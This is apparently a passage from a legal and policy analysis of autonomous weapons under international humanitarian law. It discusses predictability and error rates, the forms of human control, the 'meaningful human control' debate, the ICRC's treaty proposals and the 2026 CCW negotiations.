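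### Why a known error rate differs from an unknown one

An example with invented numbers shows what counts as good grounds. Three autonomous systems can each strike many times, and in tests each mistook 2 per cent of civilian lorries for military trucks. A commander wants to use one of them near a town where she expects 50 civilian lorries to pass. The ranges below are 95 per cent confidence intervals, a standard measure of how far a test result could be off through chance alone.

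| Tests behind the 2 per cent figure | Plausible error rate near the town | Mistaken strikes among 50 lorries |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 trials in similar conditions, 200 errors | 1.7 to 2.3 per cent | About 1 |
| 50 trials in similar conditions, 1 error | 0.05 to 10.7 per cent | Between almost none and 5 |
| 10,000 trials in a desert, 200 errors | Unknown | Unknown |

With the first system, the commander can make the assessment the law requires because she can estimate the civilian deaths. If each lorry carries two people and a strike kills both, she should expect about two. She can weigh those deaths against the value of the attack, or wait until night, when only five lorries pass and the figure falls to 0.2. A known rate doesn't make the attack lawful. Two deaths may be excessive for a minor target, and under the ICRC's stricter test, which requires every foreseeable strike to be lawful,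 a mistaken strike on a lorry might rule out the launch.

The third system's desert trials were thorough, but their results give her no upper limit on the rate for a wet street full of delivery vans. The true rate could be anywhere from 1 to 30 per cent, which means between one and thirty deaths. She could launch and be lucky, but she would have had no basis for expecting any particular result.

Soldiers always act under uncertainty, and the law doesn't forbid it. Much of that uncertainty is about the enemy, who hides things. But an unpredictable weapon leaves a commander uncertain about her own side's equipment, and her state could have reduced that uncertainty by testing the weapon in a town in peacetime. If the state had years to run that test and skipped it, it is hard to argue that it took every feasible precaution.

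Even a well-measured average error rate can mislead. Suppose the first system's errors all involved lorries with white tarpaulins, which made up 2 per cent of the test traffic. If an aid convoy of 40 such lorries drove into the area, the commander would expect 0.8 mistaken strikes based on the average, but there could be 40. If anyone had worked out why the system made its mistakes, she would have known to keep it away from aid convoys.

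### Shells, soldiers and the limits of testing

Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly say that armies have never had perfectly predictable weapons. Shells scatter, bombs fail and wind carries smoke the wrong way. Cottier similarly objects to demands that a commander be fully aware of the target area, because people have used weapons without seeing the target in real time since at least the catapult. Giacca's requirement that predictability be "sufficiently high" is a better guide to his meaning than his warning about "partially unpredictable" effects, which taken literally would cover almost every weapon. Artillery generally meets that requirement. Gunners have data from many firings on how widely a given shell scatters at a given range, so a shell resembles the first system in the table.

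The comparison with soldiers is harder to answer, because soldiers panic, disobey and misread what they see, yet no state reviews them under Article 36. One reply is that the law deals with soldiers through training, orders and punishment, none of which works on a munition. Another is that a thousand munitions running the same software can all make the same mistake at about the same time, whereas a frightened soldier's mistake is his own. These replies don't show that machines are less predictable than soldiers on average, but they do show why a state should want stronger evidence about a machine before deploying it in large numbers.

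Hagström, who ran the Swedish armed forces' weapons research programme, said that autonomous weapons could not be perfectly predictable and that nobody could realistically control for every design space. He recommended extensive testing and competent operators. Giacca could agree with this, since he never asks for perfection. They might differ over whether extensive testing is enough for a weapon with a great deal of freedom.

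If ten factors, such as light, rain, terrain and traffic, affect a weapon's performance and each can take five values, there are nearly ten million combinations (5^10) to test. If the state fixes six of those factors, for example by allowing the weapon only at sea, by day, in clear weather and against one type of target, 625 combinations remain, which engineers can test. Giacca's proposal to limit a weapon's autonomy would therefore also help make testing feasible.

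### How much predictability is enough

States could resolve this by agreeing on a maximum error rate. For example, an autonomous weapon might be allowed to mistake no more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. Civil aviation regulators take a somewhat similar approach, requiring the most catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, at around one in a billion flight hours. A threshold would give manufacturers a target and let states compare their reviews.

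An error-rate threshold couldn't replace the judgement that proportionality requires. At one error per 1,000 vehicles, a weapon that meets ten civilian cars will probably hit none of them, while a fleet of weapons that meets 100,000 will hit about 100. Whether either result is excessive depends on what the attack achieves, which an error rate doesn't measure. Unlike the storms an aircraft faces, an enemy can also look for weaknesses and exploit them. An opponent who discovers that a weapon ignores vehicles with white tarpaulins will cover its own vehicles with them, and one who wants to discredit the weapon's owner may trick the weapon into striking civilians. A rate measured before the war could therefore be out of date within a week. A threshold would work best as a minimum. A weapon that failed it would be rejected, and one that passed would still need a full review and a lawful decision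 to attack.

Governments and officials have so far described the required level of predictability in general terms, without numbers. According to Cottier, a group of European states proposed in 2022 that people should have "sufficient assurance" that a weapon will act foreseeably once activated. In a 2021 draft cited by the ICRC, the chair of the CCW's expert group called for "sufficient confidence" about a weapon's effects. Giacca hoped in 2016 that states and military experts would work out what level was necessary, and the ICRC later asked what levels of predictability and reliability were needed.

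Additional Protocol I sets no maximum error rate, no minimum number of trials and no rule on how closely tests must resemble the battlefield. It also has no rule on whether to approve a weapon when reviewers are unsure what it will do. One state could reject a weapon because its reviewers couldn't foresee what it would do in a town, and another could approve the same weapon because its reviewers had found no proof that it would do harm. Both could claim to have complied with Article 36. Since governments keep most reviews secret, other states would seldom learn which standard either had used.

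## What human control consists of, and how it compares with "meaningful human control"

Giacca comes closest to describing human control in practice when he discusses the restrictions that a legal review can attach to a weapon, such as confining it to the sea. These restrictions are human decisions, though officials may make them years before the attack, and a commander can base her decision to deploy the weapon on them. Giacca treats control as a broader subject than legal review, and his Sanremo paper ends by suggesting that the debate on control may give states "a useful baseline" for common understandings. The paper does not list the elements of control, and no later list of his is known.

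Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) did draw up such a list in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The report's findings are not official ICRC views. It begins with the concern that autonomy separates a person's decision to use force from its consequences in time, space and understanding. Boulanin and colleagues argue that the law requires a user to have "reasonable certainty about the effects" of the weapon in an attack and to be able to limit those effects. Their practical measures are of three kinds: limits on the weapon, control of its surroundings, and supervision.

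### Limits on the weapon

A force can restrict what a weapon attacks, where, for how long and with how much explosive, and can give it a shutdown mechanism. Restricting target types serves distinction, since a munition that attacks only armoured vehicles is less likely to kill a farmer on a tractor. Restricting area and time serves proportionality, because the commander has less ground to check and conditions there have less time to change. The loitering munition described earlier was allowed 100 square kilometres and two hours. If civilian traffic were spread evenly across the area, cutting those limits to two square kilometres and ten minutes would reduce expected encounters with civilians by a factor of about 600, since the munition would cover a fiftieth of the area for a twelfth of the time. A smaller warhead is a precaution against civilian harm, and a shutdown mechanism helps with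 the duty to cancel an attack.

Engineers can build most of these limits into the weapon, so they still work when the radio link fails, but they have other weaknesses. A tank whose crew is surrendering still matches the target profile. A munition can stay inside its area only if it can determine its position, and an enemy who jams or fakes satellite navigation signals can cause it to leave. A time limit is more reliable because it needs only a clock, but a fast weapon can do a lot of harm in ten minutes.

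### Control of the surroundings

A force can use fences, guards and warnings to keep civilians away from the weapon instead of restricting the weapon itself, or it can use the weapon only where there are no civilians. This serves distinction and proportionality because a mistaken strike is less likely to kill a civilian. Warnings are also a precaution in themselves. This approach works best on ground the force already holds, such as the perimeter of a base. An attacker can't fence off a town that the enemy controls. Some residents won't hear the warning or will be too ill to leave, and those who stay keep their legal protection. Clearing an area of civilians also doesn't protect wounded or surrendering soldiers.

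### Supervision

Supervision, in which a person watches the weapon and can stop it, most directly serves the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Often there is too little time to do this well. A gun defending a ship has seconds to hit an incoming missile, so its operator can do little more than decide when to leave it switched on. Slower weapons raise the same problem when one operator supervises many of them. If she supervises 200 munitions and each finds a target every ten minutes, she has an average of three seconds for each decision.

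Supervision also needs a communications link, which an enemy will try to jam, so designers have to decide in advance what the weapon does when the link fails. If it carries on attacking, nobody is supervising it. But if it stops, jamming becomes an easy defence, and armies will be tempted to let the weapon carry on instead.

People may trust a machine too much even when they have time and a working link. In March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The system had wrongly classified the jet as an enemy missile. The crew could have withheld fire, but they had very little time to question the classification and accepted it.

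Boulanin and colleagues recommend combining the measures, which makes sense because they fail in different ways. A time limit still works after the radio link fails, and a supervisor can react to villagers whom the target profiles didn't account for. But some measures can fail together, as when an enemy with good jamming equipment disables both a map boundary and a radio link.

### Four versions of human control

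Boulanin and colleagues think the competing phrases in this debate reflect, at some level, the same wish to keep people involved in the use of force. The phrases differ over how and when people should be involved. Giacca's reasoning is closest to the ICRC's legal version, in which control means whatever a person needs to obey the existing rules on attack.

The campaign group Article 36 introduced "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. It argued that hardly anyone would accept a weapon that used force with no human control, or an operator who pressed a button whenever a computer prompted him. In 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes said such control required predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user about the weapon and the setting, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability afterwards. Moyes wanted this control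 over individual attacks. Otherwise a government could call a month of strikes across a province one attack and claim that a single decision covered it.

The American formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", comes from a 2012 Pentagon directive. Michael Meier, a military lawyer who had led the US delegation in Geneva, told the Sanremo round table that senior officials check certain autonomous weapons against it before formal development and again before fielding. American officials regard "appropriate" as deliberately flexible. The right level can vary with the weapon and the task, and a person need not approve each target.

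Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch scholar of military targeting, objects to the focus on the last person to act before a strike. In a planned air attack, commanders set the aim, analysts find the target, lawyers advise, and specialists choose the bomb and estimate the civilian harm. The pilot may then drop the bomb through cloud at co-ordinates other people chose. He has little control of the kind campaigners describe, yet few would say humans had lost control of the attack. Ekelhof concludes that control is a property of the whole targeting process.

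| Version | Source | What it asks of people | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control derived from IHL (ICRC) | Existing rules on attack | Foresee the weapon's effects and limit them as the law requires | Attacks whose effects the user can't foresee or limit |
| Meaningful human control (Moyes, Article 36) | A moral and legal argument for a new rule | Understand the weapon and setting, and judge each attack in time | Attacks with no human control, or only nominal control |
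| Appropriate human judgement (United States) | Pentagon policy | Exercise the judgement that suits the weapon and task | No type of weapon, though designs must pass senior review |
| Distributed control (Ekelhof) | Study of how militaries choose and strike targets | Exercise control at many stages, from planning to strike | Nothing by itself; it shows where to look for control |

Moyes would almost certainly reject the loitering munition, since nobody at noon can understand what will happen across 100 square kilometres in the next two hours. The ICRC's version leads to the same answer unless the commander shrinks the area or keeps a link to the munition. The American formula is more permissive, because officials could find judgement at launch appropriate for a munition with a good test record. Ekelhof would sensibly ask what the planners knew about traffic between the villages, but no planner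 could have known at noon that several hundred people would set out on foot at 13.15. Spreading control across the process can also make it hard to say who should have stopped the attack.

### Whether "meaningful" means anything

American diplomats have long objected that people can read "meaningful human control" in too many ways. Two governments could deploy the same munition and disagree about whether anyone meaningfully controlled it. Supporters reply that the law already depends on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", and that they always intended negotiators to supply the detail. Moyes also prefers "meaningful" to "appropriate" because it suggests a decision that matters to a human being rather than a technical or bureaucratic step.

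The reply only partly succeeds, because "meaningful" lacks the decades of military manuals and legal argument behind "excessive". But the objection applies more strongly to the American alternative, "appropriate". A government could call almost any arrangement appropriate, whereas an operator who approves a target every twenty seconds clearly lacks meaningful control.

The phrase has nevertheless lost support in Geneva. Negotiators' drafts used other terms, and the UNODA programme for the September 2026 session lists a side event on the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The ICRC still uses the phrase in its public appeals, but in 2024 it argued that the principle should guide a treaty even if the text never mentioned human control. Specific limits on targets, area and time could put the principle into effect. That seems right, since an inspector can more easily check whether a munition shuts down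 after ten minutes than whether control was meaningful.

### Old rule or new one

Governments that oppose a treaty often accept human control but deny that it adds anything to the law. In September 2026, Russia told a preparatory meeting for the convention's review conference that human control helps ensure compliance with IHL, but that states should choose its forms and methods themselves, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Another United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgement created no legal standard beyond IHL. Austria answered at the preparatory meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. In March, Al-Monitor (2026) quoted the chair of the talks as saying that some states also wanted new rules to close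 supposed gaps in accountability.

The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) offers a way to work out how much control existing law requires by dividing the duty to verify a target into four steps: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and singling out the actual person or object. If a weapon hasn't yet found a particular tank when it is activated, the attacker can't single out that tank and so can't finish verifying at that point. This counts against the American view that a judgement at launch can be enough, but it doesn't prove that a person must complete the remaining steps. Sari goes on to map how operators and machines might share them.

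Existing law therefore supports a duty to foresee and limit a weapon's effects, by whatever means work in the circumstances. A fixed minimum, such as a person able to intervene in every attack, is much harder to derive from that law. Armies may lawfully use anti-vehicle mines in some conditions, even though nobody intervenes when a vehicle sets one off. A treaty that required live supervision in every attack would create new law.

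### The ICRC's proposals for a treaty

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for new law that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest.

Much of the ban on unpredictable weapons restates existing rules. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC backed a draft provision against using autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, and traced it to the prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Its 2021 proposal was broader and covered weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. If states read "explain" strictly, that proposal could rule out even a well-tested system like the navy's ship-recognition camera.

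The ban on weapons that target people goes clearly beyond existing law, under which enemy soldiers are generally lawful targets. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, including against soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Even an automatic gun covering a fenced strip between two armies, where no civilian ever goes, might fire on a deserter crossing with his hands up. The ICRC adds that police might adopt these weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals might obtain them. These are good policy reasons for a ban, but they would apply even to a weapon that could distinguish soldiers from civilians perfectly.

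The ICRC also wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Under current law, an attacker may strike a civilian bus while it carries troops. The bus may go back to carrying civilians before an autonomous weapon reaches it, whereas a tank remains a military object. However, the restriction would prohibit some attacks that a pilot could lawfully make.

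Giacca's "serious doubts" would only lead reviewers to reject or restrict particular weapons, one state at a time. At Sanremo, Canada's Blaise Cathcart distinguished legal review from prohibition, saying that states can prohibit weapons for other reasons even if the weapons would easily pass a review.

### What states decided in 2026

Giacca ended his paper by looking ahead to the CCW's Fifth Review Conference in December 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, that conference set up the expert group that has led the talks since. In November 2024 the group was working on a draft that would have banned the use of these weapons without "context-appropriate" human control and judgement. The draft of July 2026 still required human judgement and control and listed measures for exercising them. It no longer included an earlier restriction to objects that are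 military by nature, and it contained no ban on weapons that target people.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the agreed elements require control and human judgement, with measures for exercising them. They also require that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. Both of Giacca's concerns, judgement and predictability, are therefore in a text that every participating government accepted, though it doesn't bind them and they adopted it "without prejudging its nature". Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch also thought the report understated the group's progress, but in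 *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) it called the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The report's definition could also expand legal review. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without an operator intervening. Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari points out that a sensor might now count as part of an autonomous weapon, and need a review under Article 36, just because it could feed data to the weapon. In a large network, the combination of components could change from one strike to the next, and a reviewer can hardly test every combination.

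The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Halfway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the CCW works by consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut overnight. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by 3.30 on the Saturday morning. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

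Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments frustrated with the CCW did this when they negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could include the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants, because no single government could veto it. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both earlier treaties and would probably stay out of this one.
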